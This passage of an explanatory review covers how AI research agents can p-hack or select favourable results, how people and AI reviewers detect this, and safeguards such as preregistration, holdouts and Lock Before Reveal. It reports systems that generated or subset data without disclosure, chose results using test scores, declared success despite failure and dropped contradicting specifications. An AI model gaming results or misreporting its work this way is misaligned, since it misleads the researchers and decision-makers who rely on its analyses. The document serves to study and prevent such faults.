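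Extending a test after seeing its results also produces false positives. An ordinary significance test assumes that the company fixed the end date in advance. Suppose a team tests a change that has no effect for two weeks and, if the result is not significant, continues for two more weeks and tests all the data again. The second test can also produce a false positive, so the overall false-positive rate rises from 5% to about 8%. If the team checks ten times at even intervals and stops at the first significant result, the rate is about 19%.

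Teams are most tempted to extend a test when the result is nearly significant, which is also when extending it is most likely to mislead them. If the new version is ahead after two weeks with a p-value of 0.07, that lead stays in the data, so two more weeks of testing will produce a significant result about 17% of the time even if the change does nothing.

Meta now audits completed sessions for searches across metrics or time periods, exclusions made after the fact, and extensions of running tests. Under the audit, staff may search freely when debugging an experiment, but they are expected to base launch decisions on the metrics, success criteria and duration they fixed beforehand.

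Daley and colleagues do not say how many sessions involved p-hacking, which language model the agent used, or whether the audit has reduced the problem. Experimenters also wanted positive results before they had an agent, and the paper does not compare the two periods. Daley and colleagues do point out that an extra comparison, which used to take an analyst's time, now takes seconds.

### Looking for p-hacking in 651 papers

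The economist David Yanagizawa-Drott created the AI Policy Evaluation project, or APE, in which agents write papers on the effects of public policies, using real data and without human guidance. In March 2026, the economist Scott Cunningham used Claude Code to extract all 651 papers the project then had, as he explained in a post that Digital Humanities Now listed as *Claude Code 35*. He then had OpenAI's GPT-4o classify their methods and results, partly to find out whether the agents p-hack.

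A common test for p-hacking uses the *t-statistic*, which is an estimate divided by its standard error. A result is usually called significant if the absolute value of its t-statistic is above 1.96. If nobody selects results, these absolute values should vary smoothly across a large set of papers, with about as many just above 1.96 as just below. If analysts keep adjusting their specifications until the results become significant, there will be too few values just below 1.96 and too many just above.

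Cunningham found a pile-up of t-statistics at 2 and reported that the agents p-hacked. He withdrew the claim three days later. According to Personal Learnings' *Scott's Mixtape*, a digest of his newsletter, he realised after a reader's question that he had calculated them by dividing rounded numbers. When he left out the t-statistics of exactly 2, his measure of the pile-up fell from 1.52 to 1.02, where 1 means no pile-up.

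Rounding creates a pile-up because small rounded numbers have few possible ratios. If an estimate is 0.0244 and its standard error is 0.0137, the t-statistic is 1.78, which is not significant. A table with two decimal places shows 0.02 and 0.01, which give a t-statistic of exactly 2. Those printed numbers could come from any t-statistic between 1 and 5.

Papers by humans have the same problem. *Methods Matter* (Kranz and Pütz, 2022) re-examined an earlier study of p-hacking in economics. After adjusting for rounding, it no longer found evidence of p-hacking at the 5% level in difference-in-differences studies, which compare changes over time in a treated and an untreated group. The evidence remained for studies that used another method, instrumental variables. APE's agents use difference-in-differences most often. It accounted for 64% of 592 APE papers in a count summarised by Velikov in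 *AI One-Shot Papers*.

Even a real pile-up can arise because journals prefer significant results, rather than because of anything the analysts did. Journal selection cannot fully explain the pile-up in human papers, since Brodeur, Carrell and colleagues, in *Unpacking p-Hacking and Publication Bias*, found one in manuscripts as first submitted. It also could not have caused a pile-up in the APE papers, because Cunningham included all of them and no journal had selected them.

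The corrected figure does not show that the agents are free of p-hacking. Simonsohn (2015), in *Falsely Reassuring*, warned against pooling every p-value in a set of papers, since most belong to results that nobody had a reason to manipulate. Suppose 600 t-statistics lie close to the significance threshold. Thirty are main findings, with 20 just above the threshold and 10 just below, and the other 570 are split evenly. The ratio of results above the threshold to results below it is 2 for the main findings but only 1.03 for the whole set.

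Some searches also leave no pile-up of p-values just below the significance threshold. The research-methods blog Data Colada compared two simulated literatures in which p-hacking had raised the false-positive rate from 5% to about 30%, and only one of them showed a pile-up. A pile-up appears when each new attempt changes the p-value slightly, so the search stops just below the threshold. An agent that switches between unrelated outcomes can jump from a p-value of 0.6 to one of 0.01.

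The most direct way to fix the rounding problem would be to rerun the agents' code and calculate the t-statistics from unrounded numbers, but this would not show what the agents had tried and abandoned. In April, after the correction, *Claude Code 45* (Cunningham, 2026) described APE's agents as cautious and "honest with what they find", but this was an impression rather than a measurement.

The withdrawal is a documented correction of a finding made with an agent's help. Cunningham used Claude Code for the extraction, but it is unclear from the digest whether he or the agent decided to divide the rounded numbers.

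### Abandoned analyses in an agent's log

Claude Code saves a record of each session on the user's computer. In *Claude Code 50*, Cunningham explained that this record includes work the agent abandoned, so it can show how many attempts a finished paper left out.

He used these logs to study 300 Claude agents that had estimated how minimum wages affect employment. Some had first read a summary of papers that found job losses. When all agents had to use the same estimation method, their results were similar whatever they had read. When agents could choose the method, those that had read about job losses were about 24 percentage points more likely than the others to pick an older one, two-way fixed effects, and they reported more negative effects. Cunningham traced the shift mainly to these agents studying longer periods and using the size of each wage increase, whereas the other methods record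 only whether an increase occurred. According to Personal Learnings, the logs showed agents quietly dropping specifications that contradicted what they had read. Neither a referee nor a plan registered in advance would have revealed this.

### Automated research systems

Some AI systems carry out a whole research project, from the idea to the finished paper. In May 2026, *Science* covered a study of two of them, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. The opening of the article, reproduced by Library Learning Space (2026), reported that both systems had made up data and p-hacked, but the study itself supports a somewhat narrower description.

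In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) gave Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2 an invented task, classifying sequences of coloured shapes. They tested Agent Laboratory with its default models. In The AI Scientist v2, they replaced the model that writes code with OpenAI's o3-mini because the original was no longer available. The results come from a test of working systems on a task the researchers set, not from everyday use, and the models are now far behind the best ones.

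In one experiment, researchers mislabelled 20% or 30% of the test examples. Even a perfect classifier would then score only 80% or 70% on average, so a much higher score would mean that something had gone wrong. In five of its 20 runs, The AI Scientist v2 used only part of the supplied data or generated new data, and four of those runs reported accuracies between 97% and 100%. Its papers sometimes did not disclose this.

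Agent Laboratory did something similar in two of its 20 runs and did not mention it in either paper. In one run it generated its own dataset and logged the reason as faster training or prototyping. That run scored 66%, below the 70% limit, so the invented data did not inflate the result. Convenience seems a better explanation here than an attempt to deceive, though the paper would mislead readers either way.

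The evidence on selective reporting comes from another experiment. Machine-learning researchers are supposed to hold out the test data and choose a model by its scores on the training and validation data. Luo and colleagues took 20 projects from each system and picked five candidate results per project, ranked from best to worst on every measure. They reversed the test scores, left everything else unchanged, and asked the system to choose again. A system that ignored test scores would have chosen the same candidates.

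| System | Candidate with the best training and validation scores | Chosen with original test scores | Chosen with reversed test scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory | Best | 78.5% | 43.5% |
| Agent Laboratory | Worst | 1% | 10% |
| The AI Scientist v2 | Best | 82% | 31.5% |
| The AI Scientist v2 | Worst | 0% | 49% |

*Note: the second column gives the candidate's rank on training and validation data. Each percentage comes from 200 choices.*

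Both systems clearly use test scores to choose results, and The AI Scientist v2 does so more strongly. The experiment does not measure how much this inflated the accuracy reported in their papers. The problem is partly due to design, because both systems make test scores available when they choose a result. Developers could hide the scores until the end.

When the researchers supplied two equally valid measures of accuracy, Agent Laboratory's choice depended on which one the prompt listed first. With one of the two orders, it reported only the first measure in all 20 runs, including the ten in which the researchers had arranged for that measure to be lower, so it did not always favour the more flattering result. It also picked from the first four of 20 listed datasets in 82% of the runs where it made a choice. The AI Scientist v2, however, leaned towards easy tasks when the prompt listed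 the scores to beat. It chose datasets from the easiest of five levels 47% of the time in that case, compared with 18% when the scores were not listed.

### Finding the faults with code and logs

Luo and colleagues then tested whether a language model reviewer, Gemini 2.5 Flash, could detect four kinds of fault: unsuitable datasets, test data leaking into training, misleading choices of measure, and selection on test scores. For each fault, it judged 200 projects, half of which had the fault.

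The model was right 51% of the time when it saw only the finished paper, which is no better than chance, and 74% of the time when it also saw the code and logs. With the code and logs, it caught 78% of the faults but raised false alarms on 30% of the sound projects. It caught 67% of the cases of selection on test scores, up from 32% with the paper alone, with hardly any change in false alarms. The improvement is not surprising, because a paper usually contains no trace of the results its author discarded.

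These figures probably overstate how well such a reviewer would do in practice. The researchers inserted some of the faults by hand and gave the model specific rules for finding each type. Fewer than half of real projects are also likely to have a fault. If 100 of 1,000 projects had one, the reviewer would flag about 78 of them and 270 of the 900 sound ones, so about 22% of its warnings would be correct.

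Developers of the two systems accepted much of the criticism. NDTV's *New Study Claims AI Agents May Be "Skilled" Researchers* quoted Samuel Schmidgall, co-developer of Agent Laboratory, as saying that the core findings should be taken seriously. He added that such systems already carry warnings that they need human oversight at every stage.

An AI agent can reach a correct result through unsound reasoning. *Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, a 2026 position paper, describes coding agents that tried to rediscover a known way of identifying particles in a physics simulation. In 4 of 20 attempts with the main model and 4 of 8 with two others, the agent used reasoning that failed when conditions changed, but its result looked right and a reviewer who checked only the answer would have accepted it.

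### Cases from individual researchers

Individual researchers have described other failures in their own work. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* recounts four attempts to have agents carry out machine-learning projects. Three failed during implementation or evaluation, and the fourth led to a published paper. A recurring problem was that agents declared success despite obvious failure. Four projects are too few to estimate a failure rate, but the paper is unusual in including the attempts that failed.

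Journals usually receive only the attempts that someone thought worth submitting. Pepinsky reported at least half a dozen AI-written papers at the *Journal of East Asian Studies* with basic problems of interpretation. This count does not give a rate, because editors are most likely to recognise an AI-written paper when it is bad and may mistake a competent one, or one with a well-hidden error, for human work.

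Personal Learnings describes a well-hidden error in Cunningham's own project. Claude wrongly blamed a problem in his difference-in-differences code on contaminated control groups and a faulty software plugin. The code was comparing groups at a single point in time and never calculated the change over time that the method requires. Cunningham caught the mistake because he knew that two estimators should have given the same answer. Claude had stated its right and wrong answers with the same confidence, so its tone did not help him.

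## Studies of people checking AI-made analyses

Many people who use agents lack the kind of knowledge that let Cunningham catch Claude's mistake, and some do not check at all. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025 for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, and 70% said generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer about checking its output, 75% said they checked at least sometimes and 24% said rarely or never. Some thought checking defeated the purpose of using AI, and others had stopped checking once they came to trust it.

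The survey covered every use of generative AI, and the usual ways of checking work badly for data analysis. A quarter of those who answered compared the output with other sources, such as websites. This can confirm a date or a name, but not a correlation calculated from a company's own sales data. Another 11% said they checked when a result looked suspicious or contradicted what they knew. Kelley and colleagues warn that people who do this can miss errors that are hard to spot. Kucharski's agent gave a plausible reason for its false leisure result, so these users might not have checked it. An agent's stated confidence is often poorly calibrated, so it is not a reliable warning either.

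People had trouble checking AI-made analyses even when the tools were simpler. In *It's like a rubber duck that talks back*, Drosos, Sarkar and colleagues (2024) watched 15 people analyse data with Microsoft's Bing Chat and found that verifying the results was one of the participants' main frustrations.

### Business users looking for mistakes

People may miss errors because they are not looking for them. Virk and Liu (2025) tried to rule this out in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*. They recruited ten people who worked in marketing, sales or business development and used marketing data at least once a month, but had no professional experience of programming or data science. Each person read eight analyses of sales data from an invented television company. Llama-3.1-70B, a model now far behind the best, wrote and ran the code. Participants saw only a plain-English account of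 the method and results, which the researchers had checked against the code.

Every task came with a warning that the AI often makes mistakes and that some may be hard to notice. Participants had to restate the method in their own words before listing its faults, and the three best performers earned a $6 bonus on top of the $8 fee. Even so, the participants did not catch any flaw consistently, and all ten of them missed some flaws that could have led to a bad decision.

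Spotting many of these flaws required no technical knowledge. One task asked how much sales would rise if the company chose the best price between $800 and $1,200. The AI tested only $1,000, and five of the ten participants noticed. Most missed that an analysis of sudden peaks in sales ignored holidays, although seasonal demand is basic knowledge in marketing. In another task, the AI chose a forecasting model because its mean squared error, about 134 million, was lower than another model's. The square root, about 11,600, is roughly the size of a typical forecasting error, but nobody can judge whether that is large without knowing the usual level of sales. One marketing associate saw no obvious deficiencies in the method.

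Of the 79 flaws that participants reported, 72% involved technical content, 33% involved marketing knowledge and 41% required neither (some flaws belonged to more than one group). These percentages are not detection rates, which would also depend on how many flaws of each type the analyses contained. But they do show that people without training can spot some technical problems.

Some of the flaws are debatable. All ten participants accepted an analysis that searched for the best marketing plan only within the company's past range of spending. Virk and Liu count this as a flaw because a company could spend more than before. A statistician might defend the limit, since the data contain no evidence about larger budgets. Every analysis had at least one flaw, so the survey also could not measure how often people reject a sound one.

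### Clearer explanations

Virk and Liu then ran a second survey with 18 participants to test two changes to the explanations. They divided each explanation into separate steps, and for half of each person's tasks they also listed two alternatives to the AI's choices. With steps alone, eight of nine people noticed that the AI had tested only one price, compared with five of ten in the first survey. Only four of nine noticed when the explanation also listed alternatives.

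This was the only flaw for which the steps alone made a substantial difference, and the numbers are too small to be convincing. Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples, gives a p-value of 0.14 for eight out of nine against five out of ten. The comparison also stands out partly because it was the most favourable of many. People who saw the alternatives found the most flaws in four of the eight tasks, but in three others they found fewer than people who saw only the steps. Some participants found the alternatives too technical.

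Another approach is to let people follow the agent as it works. Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, built a spreadsheet agent called Pista that pauses after each important step, shows the formula it used and accepts corrections. Sixteen people used Pista for one task and an ordinary agent for another. They described the agent's actions in more detail with Pista, giving 4.4 relevant points on average, compared with 2.9 with the ordinary agent (p = 0.015).

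Better understanding did not clearly lead to better work. Participants met 53% of the task requirements with Pista and 50% with the ordinary agent. Sessions with Pista revealed an average of 2.1 problems, compared with 1.8 with the ordinary agent. Both differences are small for a study of 16 people. One participant said they felt less need to check thoroughly because they trusted Pista more, so a clearer display can also reduce checking.

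### What expertise changes

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. During that time, the share of sessions spent on data analysis or writing doubled to about 20%. Claude read each transcript and rated the user's expertise in that task on a five-point scale. Novices' sessions ended in "verified success" 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher. Among sessions that ran into trouble, such as repeated errors, the rate was 4% for novices and 15% for experts. Most of the overall gain came between novice and intermediate, which suggests that a working knowledge of the subject provides most of the benefit.

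A session could count as a verified success even if its analysis was wrong, because the evidence could be a passing test, saved code or a user's statement that the work was done. For example, one could count because the user was happy with a false positive. The expertise rating depended partly on what users asked Claude to verify and on whether they corrected Claude or Claude corrected them, so some of the link between expertise and success may come from how Anthropic measured expertise.

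In these sessions, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to do and which approach to take, but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the plan. In a data analysis, the agent may therefore choose how to treat missing values or calculate standard errors, and the user may not know that there was a choice to check. Experts also had more output to check per prompt, about 3,200 words compared with 600 for novices.

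### Wrong steps in the code

A wrong step is the easiest kind of error to find, because it is in the code and someone who knows the subject can recognise it. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from genetics. The agent had to identify paralogs, which are genes that arose when an ancestral gene was duplicated. It grouped genes whose names began with the same letters, so it put every gene starting with "CD" in one family. This made no biological sense and undermined that round of the research, but the researchers discovered it only in a later audit. People who read only the report can miss such steps, because agents' reports omit some of the decisions in their code.

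Even trained people with access to the code miss most errors. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, tested this at seven events in 2024, randomly assigning 288 researchers, from master's students to professors, to 103 teams. Each team had seven hours to reproduce results from a published social science paper, look for errors in its data and code, and run two robustness checks. Human-only teams used no AI, and AI-assisted teams used ChatGPT as they wished. AI-led teams had to work through ChatGPT without reading the paper, data or code.

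| | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams that reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Teams that ran two good robustness checks | 79% | 80% | 46% |

Major errors are those that could affect the paper's claims, such as a mistake in building the outcome variable. The organisers knew of errors in the papers that they had not made public, so they could also measure what teams missed. The average team missed 85% of these known errors. The share missed was about 15 percentage points higher for AI-led teams than for human-only teams, which implies that even the human-only teams missed nearly 80%.

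Human-only teams found about one more major error per team than AI-assisted teams. The p-value was 0.049 in a simple comparison and 0.006 after adjustment for factors such as team members' seniority and the event. However, the share of known errors missed was only about four percentage points higher for AI-assisted teams, a gap that chance could easily explain. The experiment therefore gives some evidence that AI assistance made people worse at finding major errors, but not on every measure. It does not show why. Participants became co-authors no matter how well they did, which may have reduced their effort.

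The results for AI-led teams are out of date because those teams used GPT-4 and GPT-4o in a chat window. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 later got at least 93% of a different set of reproduction tasks right. The results for human-only teams did not depend on a model, so they are a better guide to how well people find errors today. But those teams checked papers by other researchers, and mistakes in an agent's code may be easier or harder to find.

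### Results selected from many analyses

When a report presents one favourable analysis out of many, the code may contain no mistake to find. Miao, Pritchard and Zou asked people with PhD-level training in statistics or a related field to review 40 of the final analyses from their agents with opposing beliefs, half from each side. The reviewers saw a summary of each analysis, about as detailed as in a typical publication, but did not know that an agent had produced it or what belief the agent had. Three reviewers judged whether each analysis had an error serious enough to make the estimate untrustworthy. At least two of the three passed 31 of the 40, although analyses from opposing sides tended to reach opposing conclusions.

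The reviewers often disagreed. Miao, Pritchard and Zou measured agreement with Gwet's AC1, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level it attributes to chance. If A is the share of cases in which two reviewers agree and q is the average pass rate, then:

AC1 = (A - C) / (1 - C), where C = 2q(1 - q)

The researchers measured agreement with AC1 because a more common measure, Cohen's kappa, can be misleadingly low when most cases pass. The average AC1 was 0.30 and the pass rate was 69%, so two reviewers agreed on roughly 60% of the analyses. Two reviewers who each passed 69% of analyses at random would agree 57% of the time. With three such reviewers, at least two would pass an analysis 77% of the time, almost exactly the share in the study. The votes are therefore weak evidence of which of the 40 analyses were sound.

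The AI reviewer, GPT-5.4, agreed with the human majority on 28 of the 40 analyses, or 70%. It passed 86% of the full set, and if it passed these 40 at the same rate, it would agree with the human majority about 70% of the time by chance. These results are weak evidence that the agents' analyses were sound, but they suggest that expert reviewers would pass most such analyses.

More careful reviewers would not solve the problem, because the summary leaves out how many analyses the agent tried. Suppose two agents submit the same regression with a p-value of 0.02. One ran only that regression, while the other ran 25 independent tests and reported the one with the smallest p-value. If there are no real effects, the chance of reporting a p-value of 0.02 or lower is 2% for the first agent and 40% for the second. Their reports and final code can be identical, so rerunning the code would not reveal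 the difference. In this experiment, the reviewers saw one of the 100 specifications each agent had fitted.

An odd choice can make a reader suspicious, but the reader needs a record of the agent's work to confirm the suspicion. The biologist who worked with the DiscoveryAgent system had to look beyond statistical significance because, according to Queen and colleagues, the agent often ran many tests and emphasised the results that passed strict filters, without presenting the work as exploratory.

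### Checking with the agent's records

Queen and colleagues also tested whether an agent's research records help people find errors. They planted false statements in an agent-written paper about predicting the effects of protein mutations, then gave eight reviewers an hour each to find them. Four reviewers had only the paper and the code, and they found an average of 0.25 false statements each. The other four also had the agent's full research records and a second agent that could search them and answer questions, and they found an average of 3.50 each.

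The difference is large, but each group had only four people. Some of the planted errors may also have contradicted the records but not the code, which would have given the first group little chance of finding them. Only one of the 21 problems that group reported matched a planted error, but some of the other 20 may have been real, unplanted faults.

AI auditors also needed the records. Queen and colleagues altered 25 of 50 claims from a study of variable stars to inflate the results, then had GPT-5.6 Sol check all 50. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its warnings that were right and the share of altered claims it caught, was 0.965 with the records and 0.268 with the report alone. Random warnings would be right about half the time. If its warnings were at least that accurate with the report alone, it caught fewer than one in five altered claims.

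In both tests, the errors were statements that contradicted the agent's own work. A result selected from several analyses doesn't contradict that work, because the reported estimate did come from the reported model. Records such as the logs that improved a model's reviews of AI-written papers show that the agent tried other analyses, but the reviewer still has to judge whether the agent chose among them because of their results.

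### Fragile effects

If an agent ran only one regression, even complete records cannot show that the effect is fragile, so someone has to run another analysis. Miao, Pritchard and Zou used agents, including some with no assigned belief, to study immigration and support for welfare. The agents produced 4,392 specifications that passed AI review, and 71% of these gave a negative estimate. Someone who read a single report with a positive estimate could not tell, even from its confidence interval, that most of the other analyses gave negative estimates.

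Switching between the stock and the flow of immigrants, which strongly affected the sign of the estimate, could be enough to expose the problem. Either measure looks reasonable in a report, so a reader needs to know that the other exists and have the data to try it. A chart can reveal some fragile effects more easily, such as a correlation that depends on one tumour with extreme values, and some of the business users asked for charts instead of abstract statistics. But a chart of the reported model does not show how the result would change with a different control variable.

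Trained people can usually suggest a suitable robustness check. In the experiment by Brodeur and colleagues, every human-only and AI-assisted team proposed at least one check that was clear, feasible, new and relevant to the credibility of the method. About four-fifths of these teams reported running two. The researchers did not measure how often the checks exposed a fragile result, but the teams had the data and code they needed to look for one. The business users in the surveys by Virk and Liu had only a written explanation, so they could not have tested whether an effect was fragile.

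## Safeguards that fix the analysis before the outcomes are seen

Reviewers can rarely tell that an agent picked its result from many analyses, so preventing this selection is easier than detecting it. If an agent has to commit to an analysis before it can see the outcomes, it cannot choose the analysis based on the result it gives.

### Preregistration

In a *preregistered* study, researchers publish their hypotheses, methods and analysis plan before collecting data. Clinical trials adopted the practice early, and the American registry ClinicalTrials.gov now holds more than half a million entries. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, notes that preregistered studies tend to report smaller effects and more null results than other studies. We would expect this if the plans prevent p-hacking, although careful researchers may also be more likely to preregister.

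A plan also deals with the problem of forking paths, provided that it includes a rule for the verdict as well as the regression.

Preregistration works only if the plan is made before anyone sees the data. The registry date is good evidence of this when a team still has to recruit 500 patients. It is much weaker evidence when the user already has the data file, because an agent can run fifty specifications in minutes and the user can then register the one that gave the desired result.

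Even an honest researcher may be unable to prove that the analysis plan came before the results. Watanabe (2026), in *Is the education gap in generative AI use smaller than the internet's*, compared 16 countries using public survey data. Watanabe's records date the analysis plan about six minutes before the first draft of the results. Watanabe does not call the study preregistered, because six minutes is short enough that the computation may have come before the plan. Watanabe had also already seen some of the figures and expected the gap in AI use to be smaller.

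Vaccaro argues that preregistration is more necessary when experiments on language models are cheap, because researchers can more easily search for a favourable result, and the search leaves no trace in the paper. Vaccaro was responding to Horton and colleagues, who doubted that preregistration has any benefit when an experiment takes "$1 and 30 seconds". The proposed remedy is for each plan to disclose how many prompts and models the researcher tried beforehand. This helps only when researchers are honest, because they can leave trials out. When the data already exist, a plan is convincing only if someone else withholds the outcomes until the researcher has registered the plan.

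*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of current automated systems, lists preregistering the main comparison and disclosing every test among the steps these systems most often omit.

### Splitting the data

A user who already has the data can keep some outcomes unseen by setting aside a random part of it as a holdout. The agent explores the rest freely, commits to a single analysis, and runs it once on the holdout.

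*Evidence-Gated Research* (Guo, 2026) used simulations to measure how much it matters to test on unseen data. The decision was whether to replace a model with a modified version, and none of the versions should have passed. When Guo fixed the version before the test, it passed in 0.05% of trials. The rate rose to 3.8% when Guo used the same data both to pick the most promising of 64 versions and to test it. When Guo picked the version in the same way but tested it on fresh data, the rate was 0.06%, almost the same as for a version fixed in advance.

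Splitting the data makes estimates less precise. If the agent uses 30% of the data for its search, the confidence interval from the remaining 70% is about 20% wider than one from the whole file. A study by He and colleagues tried splitting in ten randomised experiments, using the search to find adjustment variables that would narrow the interval. Adjusting for these variables made up for most of the lost data, but the intervals were still 2% to 7% wider than unadjusted intervals from all the data. The reserved data also provides a valid test only once, because an agent that fails the test and tries again is searching in that data too.

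### Lock Before Reveal

Lock Before Reveal, the rule that He and colleagues proposed in November 2026, avoids this loss by using every observation first as evidence and then as a guide for the search. It applies to randomised experiments with a fixed outcome. The researchers divided each experiment into ten batches of up to 300 people, products or other units, and repeated four steps for each batch:

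1. *Propose.* From the second batch on, the language model suggests four new sets of adjustment variables, such as a user's activity over the past 90 days.
2. *Lock.* A fixed program uses data already released to build models that predict each unit's outcome with and without the treatment. It then freezes them.
3. *Reveal.* The program opens the next batch and uses the frozen models to give each unit a score. It never revises these scores.
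4. *Reward.* The same outcomes show which suggestions would have improved the predictions. Those suggestions join the analysis for the next batch.

Let m₁ be the predicted outcome with the treatment, m₀ the predicted outcome without it, and Y the actual outcome. If a coin flip decides who gets the treatment, the scores are:

treated unit: m₁ - m₀ + 2(Y - m₁)

untreated unit: m₁ - m₀ - 2(Y - m₀)

The estimated effect is the average of all the locked scores.

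Suppose a beer-review site tests a reminder email on a user who would post 12 ratings with the email and 10 without it, so the true effect is 2. Poor models predict 9 and 8, a difference of 1. If the user gets the email, the score is 1 + 2(12 - 9) = 7. If not, it is 1 - 2(10 - 8) = -3. These scores are equally likely and average 2, the true effect. Better models that predict 11 and 10 give scores of 3 and 1, which also average 2 but vary less.

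Bad predictions therefore add noise but no bias, as long as the agent chooses the variables behind them before it can see the coin flip and the outcome. How it finds those variables doesn't matter. If it already knew the user had received the email, it could pick the poor models and record a 7 instead of a 3.

Now suppose the site runs the experiment in three batches:

| Batch | Users | Locked adjustment variables | Average score | Standard deviation of scores |
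|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | Ratings in the past year | 3.0 | 20 |
| 2 | 100 | The same, plus ratings in the past 90 days | 1.0 | 16 |
| 3 | 200 | The same, plus days since the last rating | 2.0 | 12 |

The estimate is (100 × 3 + 100 × 1 + 200 × 2) / 400 = 2.0 extra ratings per user. For the standard error, the program multiplies each batch's size by its squared standard deviation, adds the results, takes the square root and divides by the total number of users:

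√(100 × 20² + 100 × 16² + 200 × 12²) / 400 = 0.77

The 95% interval runs from 0.5 to 3.5. After the third batch, the agent may find that its latest variables would have given the second batch an average of 2.4 instead of 1.0, but it cannot replace the recorded figure. It can use what it has learned only on batches it has not yet seen.

On null data, the rule cut the false positive rate from 11.1% to 6.8%. To check whether the models had proposed more cautious analyses under the rule, He and colleagues ran the same proposals on the complete data and reported the most significant result each time. The rate rose again, to between 8.8% and 12.1% depending on the model, so the reduction came from fixing the analysis before the outcomes were seen.

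In experiments with a real effect, adjustment narrowed the intervals by 13% to 17%, depending on the model. Achieving the average reduction of 15% without adjustment would take about 40% more participants. The benefit depended heavily on the data. With GPT-5.6 Luna, adjustment narrowed the intervals by 44% for beer ratings but did not narrow them in two of the ten experiments.

Most of this gain came from the model's first proposal, which it made without a search and before it saw any outcomes. That proposal narrowed the intervals by 11% on average, equivalent to adding about 27% more participants. A team that preregisters one sensible set of adjustment variables would therefore lose only a little precision and would not need batches.

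The guarantee requires known probabilities of treatment and batches that stay hidden until the analysis is locked. He and colleagues made their batches by dividing existing records, so the data need not arrive over time. They also needed some earlier randomised data to build the first models. In a file of school districts, small classes were not assigned at random, so the prediction errors may not cancel and the method does not protect against confounding.

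The team must also decide in advance when to stop. The interval is valid after any batch chosen beforehand but, as in an ordinary A/B test, it is not valid if the team stops as soon as the interval excludes zero.

### Preregistering for a model that does not exist yet

When a study uses a language model to label texts, ordinary preregistration does little to prevent researchers from searching for a prompt and model that give the result they want, because they can test released models before registering. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose committing to a model that has not been released yet. Researchers settle the procedure using current models, then register the prompts, settings, statistical tests and a rule for which future models are eligible. The first eligible model released after registration labels the texts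 for the final analysis.

They tested the idea on two tasks with no true effect. In one, models judged whether each of 100 peer reviews from 2020 was AI-generated. The researchers assumed that none were, since the reviews predate widely available language models. In the other, models compared 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and judged which day had fewer calories. Nothing had happened between the two days, and in the full dataset the second day had fewer calories half the time.

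The researchers tested 20 models from four companies using 11 setups that varied the wording, settings and format of the prompt. They counted a result as false if a model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-generated, or judged the second day lower in at least 53% of the pairs. For each false result, they checked whether the same setup also gave a false result on the next model.

| Task | False results | Not repeated on the next model | 95% interval |
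|---|---|---|---|
| Peer reviews | 23 | 17 (74%) | 54–88% |
| Food diaries | 44 | 32 (73%) | 58–84% |

Thomas and colleagues also preregistered their own experiment, on 25 March 2026, six days before the first eligible model, Grok 4.20, appeared. Seven setups had given a false result on the previous model, but only one of them did so on Grok 4.20. The researchers also considered a hypothetical cheat who registers the setup that had worked best or most often so far, and the protocol still blocked at least 60% of the false results.

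These percentages need a baseline, because even a setup that nobody had selected would usually fail to give a false result. In the food task, 24% of all 184 usable combinations of model and setup gave a false result, compared with 27% of setups that had given one on the previous model. Finding a setup that gave a false result on the current model therefore gave a cheat almost no advantage on the next. In the review task, the figures were 12% and 26%, so some advantage remained.

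The protocol removes the benefit of searching but leaves the new model's errors. The threshold for a false result was also low in the food task. A model that guessed at random would judge the second day lower in at least 53 of 100 pairs about 31% of the time. A one-sided test at the 5% level would require 59, and only two of the 184 combinations reached that rate. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how well the protocol blocks results that are significant by the usual standard.

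The main drawback is the wait. Someone who registered on a random day during the study would have waited a median of about ten days, and a mean of 14.5 days, for the next eligible model. The researcher also has to define eligibility precisely enough for an outsider to tell whether a new release qualifies. Using the next model did not seem to make real effects harder to detect. When Thomas and colleagues added real effects of known size to the food data, the next model confirmed them about as often as a repeat with the same model did.

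The method helps only when a language model produces part of the data. If the registered plan is a regression on existing columns, the next model will run the same code and get the same coefficients.

### A budget for false discoveries

Fixing an analysis in advance protects one test, but an agent may test hundreds of hypotheses in a row. In 99.9% of runs in Guo's simulations, a test that was valid for each candidate on its own had wrongly accepted at least one candidate by the 500th.

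A Bonferroni correction requires knowing the number of tests in advance and becomes very strict when that number is large. An alternative is to control the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of reported effects that are false, which is different from the false-positive rate. The usual method, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, requires all the p-values before any effect can be reported. *Online Rules for Control of False Discovery Rate and False Discovery Exceedance* (Javanmard and Montanari, 2016) develops a rule called LORD for hypotheses that arrive one at a time.

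*Online control of the false discovery rate in biomedical research* (2018) describes LORD, a method in which each test uses up part of an error budget and each discovery restores some of it. An analyst who keeps making discoveries can keep testing, but the significance threshold becomes stricter after a long run of tests without a discovery.

Let q be the target false discovery rate, w the starting budget, and γ(1), γ(2), γ(3) and so on a list of shrinking weights that add up to 1. The threshold for test number t is:

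w × γ(t) + (q - w) × (sum of γ(t - d) over all earlier discoveries)

Here d is the number of the test that produced the discovery. Sargsyan (2025), in *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery*, applied the rule to five attempts to improve a simple classifier. Three were real improvements and two changed essentially nothing. With q = 0.05, w = 0.025 and the weights Sargsyan used, the thresholds were:

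| Test | Real improvement? | p-value | Threshold | Discovery? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 0.00005 | 0.00134 | Yes |
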